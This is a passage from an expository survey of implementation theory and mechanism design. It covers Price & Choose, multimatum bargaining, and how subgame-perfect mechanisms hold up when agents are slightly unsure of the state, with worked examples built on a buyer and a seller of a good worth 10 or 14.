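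The proposer protects herself against revenge by paying a little more than she otherwise would have to. Suppose Victoria would give up as much as 0.5 to hurt her sister. If Sophia pays 2.5 for keeping the firm, Victoria gets 6.5 by keeping it and 5.5 by selling it. Selling out of revenge would cost Victoria 1, more than she is willing to give up, so she keeps the firm. This protection costs Sophia an extra 0.5. With two options, the proof works as long as ε is less than 40% of the gap in total value between them (here, less than 2.4).

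Paying more also makes revenge more expensive relative to the harm it does. If Sophia pays 3, selling costs Victoria 2 and Sophia 4, so Victoria gives up 50 cents for every dollar of harm. In the 10/14 game, revenge cost about 6 cents per dollar of harm, and the designer had to set the terms without knowing the buyer's temper. Sophia knows her sister and can adjust the prices accordingly. But the result covers only choosers with a limited appetite for revenge, and a proposer who misjudges that appetite can lose a lot.

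*Price & Choose* leaves open whether the game survives small errors in what the agents know about each other. The known negative results cover mechanisms with finite or countable sets of moves, but a price can be any real number.

### Sharing a risk

In Moore and Repullo's example, two partners in a risky project want to insure each other. Efficient insurance keeps the ratio of their marginal utilities constant, so if both have logarithmic utility of wealth, each always ends up with a fixed share of their combined wealth.

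Suppose the shares are equal and the second partner has 20. The first partner should pay 5 if he has 30 and receive 5 if he has 10. No one-round mechanism can guarantee this, because such a mechanism can only implement a monotonic rule. A partner who becomes poorer also becomes more cautious, so any gamble that he liked no better than paying 5 when he had 30 is still no better when he has 10. The second partner's preferences have not changed. A monotonic rule would therefore make the first partner keep paying 5 even when he is the poorer of the two. A stage mechanism can avoid this by testing his wealth with a choice of gambles. But it needs the flags and integers of the general two-agent mechanism, and the partners still have to coordinate if several payments are acceptable.

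Ogaku extends Price & Choose to a related problem in which the loss has not yet happened. Members of an insurance syndicate have kept a catastrophe risk that outside markets would not take, and they must decide who bears which part of it. The members know how each of them judges a risk, but outsiders do not. An allocation is a contract that depends on the loss and its circumstances, so a court must be able to observe these, unlike the partners' returns in Moore and Repullo's example.

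A loss can be divided in infinitely many ways, and Ogaku's menu contains every division in which nobody profits from the loss. This restriction also rules out unlimited side bets. Because prices cannot add up to zero over an infinite menu, the designer attaches weights to parts of the menu and requires the weighted average price to be zero. The mechanism also requires that each member values an extra sure dollar at exactly one dollar, whatever risk he already carries.

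The efficiency proof needs a new step, because changing the price of a single division no longer works when prices must vary continuously over the menu. Instead, the proposer starts from the prices that make the chooser indifferent and discounts each division by a small amount proportional to its total value to the two of them. The chooser then strictly prefers the divisions with the highest total value, and the proposer can make the discount as small as she likes. In equilibrium, she must therefore get the highest total value minus the chooser's average, and she can get that much only if the chosen division is efficient.

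In one of Ogaku's examples, three members judge a share of the loss by its expected cost under several stress scenarios, and they differ only in how much variation between scenarios they tolerate. The efficient division is proportional to tolerance, so members with tolerances of 1, 2 and 5 bear 12.5%, 25% and 62.5% of the loss. The result also holds when members disagree about probabilities, if they know each other's assessments.

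Several divisions may be efficient, but the members have no coordination problem, because the last one picks the division. Nobody has a stake in which efficient division he picks. In equilibrium, every member after the first gets the average of his own values, and the first gets the rest of the total, which is the same for every efficient division. In Moore and Repullo's mechanism, the acceptable outcomes may favour different agents, so the agents have a reason to disagree about which to name.

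### Bargaining with sets instead of money

When agents cannot pay each other, a mechanism cannot rely on prices. The "multimatum" in *Compromise by "multimatum"* uses the size of an offer instead. It is designed for two agents who must choose from a continuous range of policies.

1. The first agent offers a set of policies.
2. The second agent picks a policy from it, which ends the game, or rejects the set.
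3. If he rejects it, he must offer a set at least as large.
4. The first agent must then pick a policy from that set.

The outcome is a compromise, the policy that maximizes the lower of the two agents' scores. An agent's score for a policy is the share of all policies that he likes no better than that one, so his favourite scores 1. This method does not require directly comparing the strength of the agents' feelings.

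The paper uses an example with two Roman consuls, Caesar and Bibulus. Suppose policies run from 0 to 1, Caesar's ideal is 0, Bibulus's is 1/2, and each prefers policies closer to his ideal. Caesar's score for a policy *x* is 1 − *x*, and Bibulus's is 2*x* as long as *x* is at most 1/2. The compromise is the policy that gives them equal scores, which is 1/3, where both scores are 2/3. If Bibulus's ideal were 1 instead, the compromise would be 1/2. The rule is therefore not monotonic, because when Bibulus's ideal moves from 1 to 1/2, the compromise moves from 1/2 to 1/3 even though 1/2 becomes his favourite policy and Caesar's ranking stays the same.

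In equilibrium, Caesar offers every policy that Bibulus likes no better than 1/3. These are the policies from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1, which make up two-thirds of the range. Bibulus picks 1/3. He is indifferent between 1/3 and 2/3, but Caesar can break the tie by adding a policy just above 1/3 to his offer.

Bibulus would not gain by rejecting the offer. He would have to offer at least two-thirds of the range in return, and the worst set of that size for Caesar runs from 1/3 to 1. Caesar would pick 1/3 from it. Caesar cannot gain by offering a smaller set either. If he wants 0.3, he can offer only policies that Bibulus likes no better than 0.3, which make up 60% of the range. Bibulus would then reject the set and offer everything from 0.4 to 1, also 60%, and Caesar would have to settle for 0.4.

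The general proof uses the same two arguments. If an agent picks his favourite from a set that covers a share *s* of all policies, his score is at least *s*, because he likes nothing else in the set more. The size of Caesar's offer therefore guarantees Caesar a minimum score if Bibulus rejects it. An offer that leaves Bibulus with less than the compromise score must cover a share of policies smaller than that score. Bibulus can then reject it and offer nearly all the policies that Caesar likes no better than the compromise, and Caesar will pick the compromise from them.

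Both parts rely on the two scores being equal at the compromise. This holds if each agent can always find a slightly better policy nearby. The proof also assumes that the policies an agent ranks equal to any given one make up a zero share of the range.

Like the chooser in Price & Choose, the second agent can hurt the first while losing little himself. Caesar's offer has to include policies he hates, because it would be too small without them. If Bibulus picked 0.7 out of spite, his own score would fall from 0.67 to 0.6 and Caesar's from 0.67 to 0.3. *Compromise by "multimatum"* identifies the second agent's social preferences as a question for experiments.

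The designer also has to decide how to measure a set before she knows what the agents want. Suppose the consuls are planning a square park with sides of up to 1 kilometre, and one wants it as small as possible and the other as large as possible. The compromise is a park with sides of 500 metres if the designer measures policies by the length of the side, but half a square kilometre, with sides of about 707 metres, if she measures them by area. With a suitable measure, any efficient policy except the agents' favourites can be the compromise.

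### What the designer gives up

The sale of the 10/14 good shows how Price & Choose limits a designer who wants a particular rule. Suppose the options are trade and no trade, and the seller posts the prices. She charges 7 for the good if it is worth 14 and 5 if it is worth 10, and she offers the buyer the same sum for not trading. The price rises with quality without a court, a fine or a third party, but only by 2 when the value rises by 4. If higher quality costs the seller 3, she will not provide it, whereas she would under the challenge mechanism, where the price rises by the full 4.

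Weights like Ogaku's would help. If the price of trade plus nine times the price of no trade had to be zero, the seller would charge 12.60 or 9, and the extra 3.60 would cover her cost. As the weight on no trade grows, the game approaches a take-it-or-leave-it offer by the seller, in which no money changes hands if the buyer refuses. The designer can change the buyer's share of the gains but cannot make the price vary with quality however she likes.

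The seller can also lose by taking part. If the good turned out to cost her 12 and be worth only 10, they would rightly not trade, but she would owe the buyer 5. The published version of *Price and Choose* (Echenique and Nuñez, 2025) extends the result to settings with an outside option and to caps on prices.

Both games also select outcomes based only on the agents' own interests. Moore and Repullo's manager wants hard work from a team that would rather shirk. If shirking has the highest total value for the team, the team chooses it in every equilibrium of Price & Choose. The multimatum always ends in a policy that no alternative improves on for both agents. A challenge mechanism can make the team reveal what it knows and then impose the manager's choice, but the workers must be able to pay fines large enough to deter every lie. If there are only two workers, someone outside the team must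 also be ready to keep the fines.

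## When agents are slightly unsure of the state

In all the games so far, the agents know the state for certain, and each knows that the others know it. Real buyers and sellers learn about quality by inspecting the good, and they can make mistakes. Aghion and colleagues asked what happens to the 10/14 game if such mistakes are possible but extremely rare. They kept the fine of 9, the counter-offer of 6 and all the payoffs. The only change is that each party, instead of seeing the quality, privately receives a signal, "high" or "low", which is almost always correct. Economists call such a small departure from complete information an information perturbation.

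When agents can be wrong about the state, honest play stops being an equilibrium, and for some patterns of error there is an equilibrium in which the good always sells for 10. Both problems remain however rare the errors become.

### Why the seller believes a lie

Suppose the buyer is a much better judge of quality than the seller. The table shows how likely each pair of signals is for each value, where ε is a small number. The last two columns give the expected number of sales with each pair when ε is 1% and there are 40,000 sales, half of them for goods worth 14.

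| Buyer's signal, seller's signal | Probability if worth 14 | Probability if worth 10 | Sales of goods worth 14 | Sales of goods worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | 1 − ε − ε² | ε²/2 | 19,798 | 1 |
| high, low | ε | ε²/2 | 200 | 1 |
| low, high | ε²/2 | ε | 1 | 200 |
| low, low | ε²/2 | 1 − ε − ε² | 1 | 19,798 |

The seller's signal is wrong in about 1 sale in 100, and the buyer's in 1 in 10,000. When their signals differ, the buyer's is right in 200 cases out of 201.

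Now suppose the parties play as they did under complete information. The buyer reports what he saw, and the seller challenges a report of "low" if she saw "high". Under complete information, a seller who saw "high" and heard "low" would know that the buyer was lying. Here her own signal may be wrong, and because she expects him to be honest, she concludes that the good is almost certainly worth 10. An honest buyer would refuse the counter-offer and leave her with about −4, so she lets the report stand and takes 10.

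The buyer can foresee that if he sees "high" but says "low", the seller will blame her own signal and he will get a good worth 14 for 10. So he lies, and honest reporting is not an equilibrium. More accurate signals do not help, because as ε shrinks, the buyer's errors become rarer relative to the seller's, and a seller who hears an unexpected "low" is even surer that the mistake is hers.

### Lying just often enough

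Aghion and colleagues prove that when ε is small, there is no equilibrium in which the buyer lies very rarely and the seller challenges almost every lie. Such an equilibrium might seem possible, because a seller who knows that the buyer sometimes lies has a reason to trust her own signal. Suppose a seller who saw "high" almost always challenges, and one who saw "low" almost never does. A buyer who saw "high" then gets about 0 by saying so and about −1 by lying. A buyer who saw "low" gets about 0 by saying so and −4 by saying "high". In both cases he strictly prefers the truth, so he never lies. But then the seller believes him and does not challenge, which contradicts the supposition.

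There is an equilibrium in which the seller challenges less often. With the numbers in the table, a buyer who saw "high" lies about 2.8% of the time, and a seller who saw "high" challenges a report of "low" about 81% of the time. When this seller hears "low", the chance that the buyer is lying is about 74%, which makes her indifferent between challenging and keeping quiet. The buyer is also indifferent, because a lie gives him an 80% chance of losing 1 and a 20% chance of gaining 4. The good worth 14 sells for 14 in about 97% of cases.

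If errors become ten times rarer, lies do too, but the seller still leaves about a fifth of the suspicious reports unchallenged. Prices therefore approach those the designer wanted, but the seller's behaviour does not approach what it was under complete information.

Takahashi and Tercieux (2020), in *Robust equilibrium outcomes in sequential games under almost common certainty of payoffs*, show that the right outcome is robust in almost every finite stage mechanism that fully implements a rule. An outcome is robust if some equilibrium comes close to it under every sufficiently small perturbation. They prove that every game, apart from exceptional cases, has at least one robust outcome, and that any robust outcome must be subgame-perfect in the original game. If the mechanism fully implements the rule, even when agents may randomize, its only subgame-perfect outcome is the right one, so the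 right outcome is robust.

This result concerns perturbations with a fixed list of signals. If the list can grow as the errors shrink, Takahashi and Tercieux do not know whether the outcome found by solving a game backwards always survives.

*Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (2021) adopts this weaker goal from the start. The designer wants at least one equilibrium to give nearly the right outcome under every small perturbation. The paper also gives conditions under which no finite mechanism can produce the right outcome in every equilibrium.

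Even the good equilibrium has a cost, because people now pay the fines. In about 2% of sales of goods worth 14, the seller catches the buyer lying and he pays 15. In about 0.8% of sales of goods worth 10, she challenges an honest buyer, who refuses the counter-offer, and both pay 9. Traders also seem unlikely to find such a delicate balance of lies and challenges without a lot of practice. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues have tested the mechanism with slightly noisy signals in the laboratory.

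### How an empty threat becomes credible

For their second result, Aghion and colleagues use a different pattern of errors. When the signals differ, the low signal is almost certainly right, whoever received it. This could happen if either party might overlook a defect but neither is likely to imagine one. The table again uses an ε of 1%, but with 60,000 sales.

| Buyer's signal, seller's signal | Probability if worth 14 | Probability if worth 10 | Sales of goods worth 14 | Sales of goods worth 10 |
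|---|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | 1 − ε² | ε² | 29,997 | 3 |
| high, low | ε²/3 | ε/2 | 1 | 150 |
| low, high | ε²/3 | ε/2 | 1 | 150 |
| low, low | ε²/3 | 1 − ε − ε² | 1 | 29,697 |

Suppose the buyer says "low" whatever he saw, the seller never challenges, and the buyer would refuse the counter-offer if she did. Under complete information, subgame perfection ruled out this Nash equilibrium when the good was worth 14 because the buyer would actually accept the counter-offer, but with these signals he would refuse it.

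Because the agents are no longer sure of the state, the solution concept has to specify what they believe. A sequential equilibrium consists of a strategy for each agent and a belief for each point at which an agent may have to move. It must meet two conditions.

- **Sequential rationality.** At every point, including points that play never reaches, each agent's strategy is the best available, given his beliefs and the other agents' strategies.
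- **Consistency.** The beliefs must be the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives when agents make every possible move with at least a tiny probability, as these mistakes become rarer and rarer.

Bayes' rule alone does not determine what an agent should believe after a move that nobody was supposed to make. The rule can be applied if we imagine that agents sometimes make such moves by mistake.

Sequential rationality can be checked from the last move backwards.

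1. A challenged buyer believes that the seller saw "low". Even if he saw "high" himself, the good is worth 10 in 150 such cases out of 151. Aghion and colleagues treat this as certainty, which makes no difference to his choice. Accepting would give him 10 − 9 − 6 = −5, and refusing gives him 5 − 9 = −4, so he refuses.
2. The seller expects him to refuse. A challenge would leave her with about 7 − 9 = −2 if she saw "high" and about 5 − 9 = −4 if she saw "low". She gets 10 by keeping quiet, so she never challenges.
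3. A buyer who saw "high" gets about 14 − 10 = 4 by saying "low" and about 0 by saying "high". A buyer who saw "low" gets about 0 by saying "low" and −4 by saying "high". So he says "low" in both cases.

The challenged buyer's belief is also consistent. The seller is not supposed to challenge, so the buyer has to treat a challenge as a mistake and work out which kind of seller made it. Suppose a seller who saw "low" challenges by mistake once in a million times, and one who saw "high" once in a trillion. A buyer who saw "high" is about 200 times as likely to face a seller who saw "high" as one who saw "low". But mistaken challenges are a million times as common among sellers who saw "low", so about 5,000 out of every 5,001 challenges to such a buyer come from them. As the mistakes become rarer, the buyer becomes certain that the challenger saw "low".

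Under complete information, the buyer knows that the good is worth 14, and nothing the seller does by mistake can change his mind. If there is a chance, however small, that he is wrong, a surprising move by the seller can convince him that he is.

The good therefore always sells for 10. If half the goods are worth 14, the price is wrong in half of all sales, whether errors occur once in a hundred sales or once in a billion.

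The buyer's belief may seem strange because he treats a challenge, which is supposed to expose a lie about a good worth 14, as evidence that the good is worth 10. Aghion and colleagues check this belief with forward induction, a test that game theorists use to exclude implausible beliefs. Under this test, an agent should not attribute a surprising move to someone who could only have lost by making it. But a seller who saw "low" could have gained from a challenge, because she would get 15 if the buyer accepted, so the test allows the buyer to believe that she did see "low".

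### When the buyer trusts himself

This equilibrium depends on the buyer deferring to the seller. If the buyer is the better judge, as in the first table, a buyer who saw "high" thinks the good is worth 14 whatever the seller saw. He would accept the counter-offer, so a seller who saw "high" would challenge him.

With a fine of 9, however, the seller's threat to challenge, which was empty in the complete-information game, becomes credible. In one equilibrium, the buyer always says "high" and the seller would challenge any report of "low". Since the buyer never says "low", she can believe that a buyer who did must have seen "high" and would accept the counter-offer. A buyer who saw "low" gets about −4 whether he overpays or tells the truth, so he is willing to overpay, and the good always sells for 14.

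A fine of 8.5 rules this out, for the same reason as under complete information. With the signals in the first table, a buyer who saw "high" lies about 3% of the time in the only sequential equilibrium left. So a designer who is confident that the buyer knows his own valuation can still get nearly the right price in this game by calibrating the fine.

### From one game to every stage mechanism

The failure of honesty carries over to Moore and Repullo's two-phase mechanism, with any finite number of types. Suppose each agent's signal is much more reliable about his own type than about the other's. A challenger who expects honesty then agrees with whatever the other agent announces, so the mechanism applies the choice rule to two unchecked reports. Aghion and colleagues prove that for some arbitrarily small perturbations of this kind, the mechanism has an honest equilibrium without randomization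 only if the rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no agent could ever gain by lying to a designer who took all reports at face value.

A fixed price meets this requirement. If the parties trade at 12 when the buyer reports a value of 14 and do not trade when he reports 10, he has no reason to lie. A price equal to the reported value does not meet it, because he would always report 10. A strategy-proof rule is also Maskin monotonic if nobody is indifferent between any two outcomes it can select.

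If honesty also requires the challenger to name the type she observed, even a strategy-proof rule does not help. Aghion and colleagues prove that for some small perturbations, no sequential equilibrium, with or without randomization, comes close to honest play by both agents in both phases. This result is less damaging than it sounds, because a challenger who sides with an honest announcement against her own faulty signal counts as dishonest even though she helps to produce the right outcome.

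The paper's main theorem applies to every stage mechanism with finitely many states, stages and moves in which everyone sees the earlier moves. If such a mechanism fully implements a rule that is not monotonic, there are arbitrarily small information perturbations under which it has a sequential equilibrium whose outcome, in some state, does not approach the right one as the perturbations shrink. The theorem covers preferences of any form, with or without money.

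The proof generalizes the buyer's empty threat. Because the rule is not monotonic, it selects some outcome *a* in state θ but not in state φ, even though *a* does not fall in anyone's ranking from θ to φ.

1. In state θ, the mechanism has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that leads to *a*. By Maskin's argument, the same strategies are a Nash equilibrium in φ, where *a* is wrong.
2. Aghion and colleagues choose signals that are always correct except in state θ. There, with probability ε, one agent picked at random receives the signal φ. An agent who receives φ therefore thinks that the state is almost certainly φ, but he may be the only one with the wrong signal.
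3. All agents with either signal follow the strategies from state θ. If an agent with the signal φ sees somebody else depart from them, he concludes that his own signal was wrong and that the state is θ.
4. As long as nobody has departed from these strategies, he cannot gain by doing so. In θ they are an equilibrium, and in φ the outcomes within his reach are still no better for him than *a*.
5. After somebody else's departure, he believes that the state is θ. The strategies are subgame-perfect there, so continuing to follow them is his best choice.

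If he has departed from the strategies himself, he plays his best reply to the others. His beliefs are consistent because the proof assumes that agents with the signal θ make mistakes far more often than agents with the signal φ. When the state is φ, all the agents therefore behave as if it were θ, and the outcome is *a*.

In the 10/14 game, θ is the state in which the good is worth 10. Both parties see "high" when it is worth 14, but one of them occasionally sees "high" when it is worth 10. A challenged buyer who saw "high" concludes that he made the mistake.

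The integer contests of the general mechanism do not avoid this problem. Aghion and colleagues extend the theorem to mechanisms in which agents can name any whole number, as long as they always have a best reply to the others' strategies. Moore and Repullo's general mechanism satisfies this condition if, for example, the set of outcomes is finite. The theorem also applies to the mechanism in Maskin and Tirole's more general result. Aghion and colleagues use this to defend the view that asset ownership matters because contracts cannot do everything. For games with a continuum of moves, such as the posted prices in Price & Choose, they expect a similar result with a slightly different equilibrium concept, but they do not prove it.

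### Monotonic rules survive

Chung and Ely (2003) had already found the same pattern for another way of excluding implausible equilibria. *Implementation with Near-Complete Information* studies one-round mechanisms and Nash equilibria in which nobody uses a strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Under complete information and strict preferences, almost any choice rule can be fully implemented in this sense, but with slight uncertainty about the state, only monotonic rules can.

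Chung and Ely trace the problem to the lack of a closed graph. A solution concept has a closed graph if, whenever a sequence of games approaches a limit game, any limit of their equilibria is an equilibrium of the limit game. Nash equilibrium has this property, so adding a little doubt cannot create an equilibrium far from all the old ones. Subgame perfection lacks it, because an equilibrium that it rules out under complete information can be the limit of equilibria that it allows when there is a little doubt. They argue that a planner who wants every equilibrium to be good, and who admits even the slightest uncertainty, should insist on a concept with a closed graph. That brings the planner back to Nash equilibrium and Maskin's condition.

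Monotonic rules can pass this test. Aghion and colleagues call a rule robustly implementable if some mechanism has an equilibrium with nearly the right outcome under every small perturbation, and no equilibrium with any other outcome. They prove that, with three or more agents, a rule is robustly implementable if it satisfies no veto power and a slightly stronger form of monotonicity, and if each agent can always receive something worse than what the rule gives him. When agents can pay money and their utility rises one for one with it, every monotonic rule that picks a single outcome in each state meets these conditions.

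Their mechanism modifies Maskin's. In his version, an agent whose objection fails leaves the outcome unchanged, so he loses nothing by objecting and might do so if he is slightly unsure of the state. In the modified version, a failed objection gives him an outcome he likes strictly less than the consensus outcome. Honest agreement is then strictly better for him than any alternative, and remains so if his doubt is small enough. False agreements fail because somebody strictly gains by objecting, even with small doubts. The mechanism still uses an integer contest for wider disagreement. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022) later built a mechanism for monotonic rules that is also robust to information perturbations and takes account of randomized strategies. It needs only arbitrarily small payments, which nobody makes in equilibrium.

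A designer can also replace a non-monotonic rule with a monotonic one that is almost the same. Suppose the buyer pays 10 or 14 as before but receives the good only 99% of the time. If he were offered the last 1% for an extra 0.11, he would decline when the good is worth 10, because the extra chance is worth 0.10 to him, and accept when it is worth 14, because the chance is then worth 0.14. So paying 10 for a 99% chance falls in his ranking when the value rises from 10 to 14, whereas paying 10 for the good with certainty did not. The new rule is therefore monotonic, and a one-round mechanism can implement it. However, in 1% of cases the rules forbid a sale that would benefit both parties, and they would be tempted to ignore the rules and trade anyway.

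### Which doubts a designer should fear

The theorem shows that some small doubts produce a bad equilibrium, but not that all do. How much this matters to a designer depends on whether the agents are likely to have doubts of that kind.

The perturbations Aghion and colleagues consider are modest in some respects. Agents are almost sure of the state, almost sure that the others are almost sure, and so on. They also care only about the outcome and the state, not about the messages themselves. This rules out the kind of perturbation Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine studied in 1988, when they showed that refinements of Nash equilibrium can fail if there is a small chance that an agent has unusual payoffs, such as a liking for a particular move.

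In another respect, the theorem is demanding, because step 3 of the proof requires an agent to change his mind about his own preferences in response to what somebody else did. This is plausible for a machine with hidden faults, since its maker may know more about its value to the buyer than the buyer does. It is much less plausible for a painting that the buyer wants because he likes looking at it.

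*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, a 2016 Bank of England working paper, therefore considers only perturbations in which each agent knows more about his own preferences than the others do. It points out that many rules people use in practice are not monotonic, so a test that only monotonic rules can pass does not distinguish the non-monotonic rules in use from rules that nobody uses.

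Restricting the doubts in this way does not bring honesty back to the 10/14 game. The seller in the first table believes a lie because the buyer knows more than she does, and she would believe it even more readily if his signal were perfect. She hears his report before she decides whether to challenge, so she can always use it to correct her own signal. *Getting dynamic implementation to work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by having both agents report before either hears the other. According to Takahashi and Tercieux, every sequential equilibrium of that mechanism stays close to the intended one under small perturbations, as long as the agents know their own payoffs.

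## Simultaneous reports in place of turns

If the buyer and the seller report simultaneously, the buyer's false "low" can no longer make the seller doubt her own signal. But simultaneous reports bring back the agreed lie, which is why Moore and Repullo let the agents take turns. Later mechanisms deal with agreed lies in other ways, and most build on an idea that Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima published in 1992.

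### A hundred small reports

Abreu and Matsushima cut the decision into many small pieces. Every agent reports the state separately for each piece, and the first agent to lie pays a fine. The fine can be small because it only has to exceed what an agent could gain by lying on a single piece.

They assume at least three agents, so that the designer can ignore a lone dissenter. *Three Essays on Implementation Theory* (Sun, 2015) extends a sequential version of the idea to two agents, provided that the designer can respond to every disagreement with an outcome that leaves a lone liar no better off. The example with the 10/14 good meets this condition. Suppose the buyer and the seller fill in forms at the same time, under these rules.

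1. The buyer gives a test answer, "high" or "low". In a random 1% of sales, this answer alone decides what happens. If it is "high", he buys the good for 12, and if it is "low", there is no sale.
2. The seller gives a reference answer, "high" or "low". She pays 0.30 if it differs from the buyer's test answer.
3. Each party writes "high" or "low" on each of 100 lines. Every line settles a hundredth of the price, which is 0.14 if both wrote "high" and 0.10 if both wrote "low". If they differ, the buyer pays 0.14, the seller receives 0.10 and a third party keeps the rest.
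4. Whoever is first to write a line that differs from the reference answer pays 0.05. If both do so on the same line, both pay. Every such line also costs its writer 0.001.

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy does better no matter what the other agent does. We can solve this game by deleting such strategies one after another.

The buyer's test answer doesn't affect his other payments, and an honest answer is worth 0.02 more to him than a false one, so he answers honestly. The seller can predict this. A false reference would cost her 0.30 and could save her at most 0.15 in other fines, so she gives the true one.

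When the good is worth 14, the buyer writes "high" on line 1 whatever he expects the seller to write. If she writes "low", he could also write "low" and save 0.04 on the price, but he would pay 0.05 for being among the first to lie. If she writes "high", his "low" does not reduce the price and costs him at least 0.001. The seller also writes "high", because a "low" from her never raises the price and always costs her something. With no lies on line 1, line 2 is the first place where anyone could lie, so the same argument applies there, and then on each line up to line 100. Similar reasoning works when the good is worth 10.

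No fine here exceeds 0.30, compared with a fine of 9 in the challenge game. In general, the fine for the first lie must exceed an agent's whole stake divided by the number of lines, which is 4/100 here. A designer can make the fines a tenth as large by using ten times as many lines.

The outcome is wrong in the 1% of sales that the test answer decides. Economists call this virtual implementation, meaning that the right outcome occurs with probability as close to one as the designer likes. Abreu and Matsushima's 1994 mechanism gives the right outcome every time. In the example, it would use the test answer only if some line differs from the reference. But then a false test answer is never better for the buyer than an honest one, and is worse only if somebody else makes a mistake. Chung and Ely's result shows that predictions which exclude such strategies can fail when agents have slight doubts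 about the state.

Small fines also require a long chain of reasoning. The example takes 102 rounds of deletion, and each party must trust the other to have followed all of them. This is hardest to believe when the agents all prefer the same lie, as in Moore and Repullo's team that would rather shirk. Suppose each of three workers gains 4 if the manager accepts a false report. If all of them lie on all 100 lines, each gains 4 and pays 0.15. A worker who waits one line longer than the others before lying saves about 0.05, and the theory relies on that saving to rule out the joint lie.

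Sun combines the same idea with Moore and Repullo's challenges. The agents announce the state in turn over many rounds, and the last one to lie pays a fine. Challenges at the end establish the truth, but the test options are used only with a tiny probability, so small fines are enough there too. The right outcome occurs with certainty. Sun concedes that the game gets longer as the fines shrink, and that it still has the problem of slightly unsure agents. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) uses a similar construction to shrink the fines when at least three agents can support their reports with evidence.

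### Two reports are enough for monotonic rules

If the choice rule is monotonic, a designer can do without the long chain of turns. In the mechanism in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022), each agent reports his own preferences and, separately, everybody's preferences. All the reports are simultaneous, and no one announces an integer.

In the monotonic version of the price rule, the buyer pays 10 or 14 for a 99% chance of getting the good. Suppose the good is worth 14 to him, but both parties claim in their reports on everybody that it is worth 10. The buyer's report on himself then works as a challenge. If he says there that he values the good at 14, the designer may give him the last 1% for another 0.11, which leaves him 0.03 better off. A buyer who values the good at 10 would lose 0.01 on the same trade.

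The buyer's gain is tiny, but it gives him a reason to be honest about himself, and fines then lead both parties to report the truth about him. If their reports on everybody disagree about the buyer, the designer compares the seller's version with what the buyer said about himself. If they match, the buyer pays the seller a fine, and if they don't, both pay the designer. So once the buyer is honest about himself, the seller does best to report the truth about him. The buyer then has to tell the same truth in his report on everybody, because he would pay a fine for contradicting her, so the two can't keep to an agreed lie.

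Chen and colleagues also need to ensure that an agent is never indifferent about his report on himself when it matters. They therefore add a small chance of a lottery that everyone dislikes but in which an honest report is strictly best. No lottery takes place if the reports agree and nobody has grounds for a challenge.

The original price rule shows why the mechanism needs monotonicity. If the buyer gets the good for certain at a price of 10, the designer can make no offer that he would accept at a value of 14 and refuse at a value of 10. His report on himself then changes nothing as long as both parties agree on "low", so he can lie in that report too. The seller would pay a fine if she alone told the truth, so the lie is an equilibrium.

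The proof covers equilibria in which agents randomize, which many earlier results for one-round mechanisms left out. Payments matter because, without them, some monotonic rules have no finite mechanism that excludes bad randomized equilibria, as Matthew Jackson showed in 1992. Two agents are enough, but the fines must then exceed any difference the outcome could make to them. The payments can be arbitrarily small if there are at least three agents and the rule is monotonic even without payments.

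### Report together, then test

A mechanism still needs a second stage to implement the original price rule. The simultaneous report (SR) mechanism, from *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, has exactly two stages. Sun describes an early version for the 10/14 good.

1. The buyer and the seller each announce "high" or "low" at the same time. If they agree, they trade at 14 or 10 and the game ends.
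2. If they disagree, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and may buy the good for 6. If he refuses, a coin toss decides who gets it.

The seller ends up with 15 if the buyer's choice confirms her report, and with −9 if it does not. Accepting confirms a report of "high" and refusing confirms a report of "low". The test is the same as in the challenge game, so the buyer accepts if the good is worth 14 and refuses if it is worth 10. The gains are as follows, with the buyer's listed first.

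| Buyer's report, seller's report | Value is 14 | Value is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| high, high | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| high, low | −1, −9 | −4, 15 |
| low, high | −1, 15 | −4, −9 |
| low, low | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |

When the good is worth 14, the seller does better reporting "high" whatever the buyer says, since she gets 14 instead of −9 or 15 instead of 10. When it is worth 10, she does better reporting "low", which gives her 15 instead of 14 or 10 instead of −9. The buyer expects her to be honest, so he is honest too, and because their reports always agree, no test takes place.

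The seller's reward has to be more than 14, because she gets 14 when both report "high" and the good is worth only 10. If she exposes that lie and the buyer refuses, he has paid only 9, so a third party has to add 6 to bring the reward to 15. A fine of 15 on the buyer would cover the reward in every case.

A reward of 15 is also barely enough. If both are about to say "high" for a good worth 10, the seller gains by saying "low" only if she is at least 96% sure that the buyer would choose sensibly in the test. A reward of 30 lowers the threshold to 59%. The buyer's choice is as fragile as in the challenge game, since a mistake costs him only 1 but costs the seller 24.

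In the general version, any number of agents are arranged in a circle, and each reports his own type and his predecessor's. If every agent's report on himself matches his neighbour's report on him, the designer applies the choice rule. Otherwise, she finds the first agent in the list whose report on himself conflicts with his neighbour's. He pays a fine and chooses from a menu with one option for each type, where an agent of any type strictly prefers the option for that type. The neighbour who reported on him receives a reward if his choice confirms her report and pays the same amount if it does not. The payments are larger for agents earlier in the list, so that nobody gains by creating or hiding one conflict to influence a later one.

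### What the agents have to believe

Backward induction makes a strong assumption about how people react to surprises. Suppose the good is worth 14 and the seller in the challenge game is certain that the buyer will say "high", but he says "low". Subgame perfection requires her to keep believing, despite the surprise, that he will choose sensibly if she challenges him. If the good is useless to her, so that a refusal leaves her with −9, she lets the lie stand once she thinks there is more than about a 21% chance that he would refuse the counter-offer, and a buyer who expects this will lie.

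A weaker concept, initial rationalizability, goes back to work by Elchanan Ben-Porath in 1997. It deletes strategies in rounds.

- In the first round, it deletes every strategy that is not a best reply, at each point where the agent may have to move, to any beliefs he could hold.
- In each later round, an agent must begin the game certain that the others use strategies that have survived so far. It deletes whatever is not a best reply to such beliefs.
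- After an event to which he had given no probability, an agent may believe anything.

Agents therefore start out rational, sure that the others are rational, sure that the others are sure of this, and so on, but the concept allows them to lose this confidence after an unexpected move. In the challenge game, the lie about the good worth 14 is initially rationalizable for the reason just given.

In the SR mechanism, the seller makes her only decision before anything can surprise her. The buyer may be surprised when their reports differ, but his choice between buying at 6 and tossing a coin depends only on what the good is worth to him, not on what he now thinks of her. Three rounds of deletion leave only honest reports. The first fixes the buyer's choice in the test, the second fixes the seller's report, and the third fixes the buyer's report.

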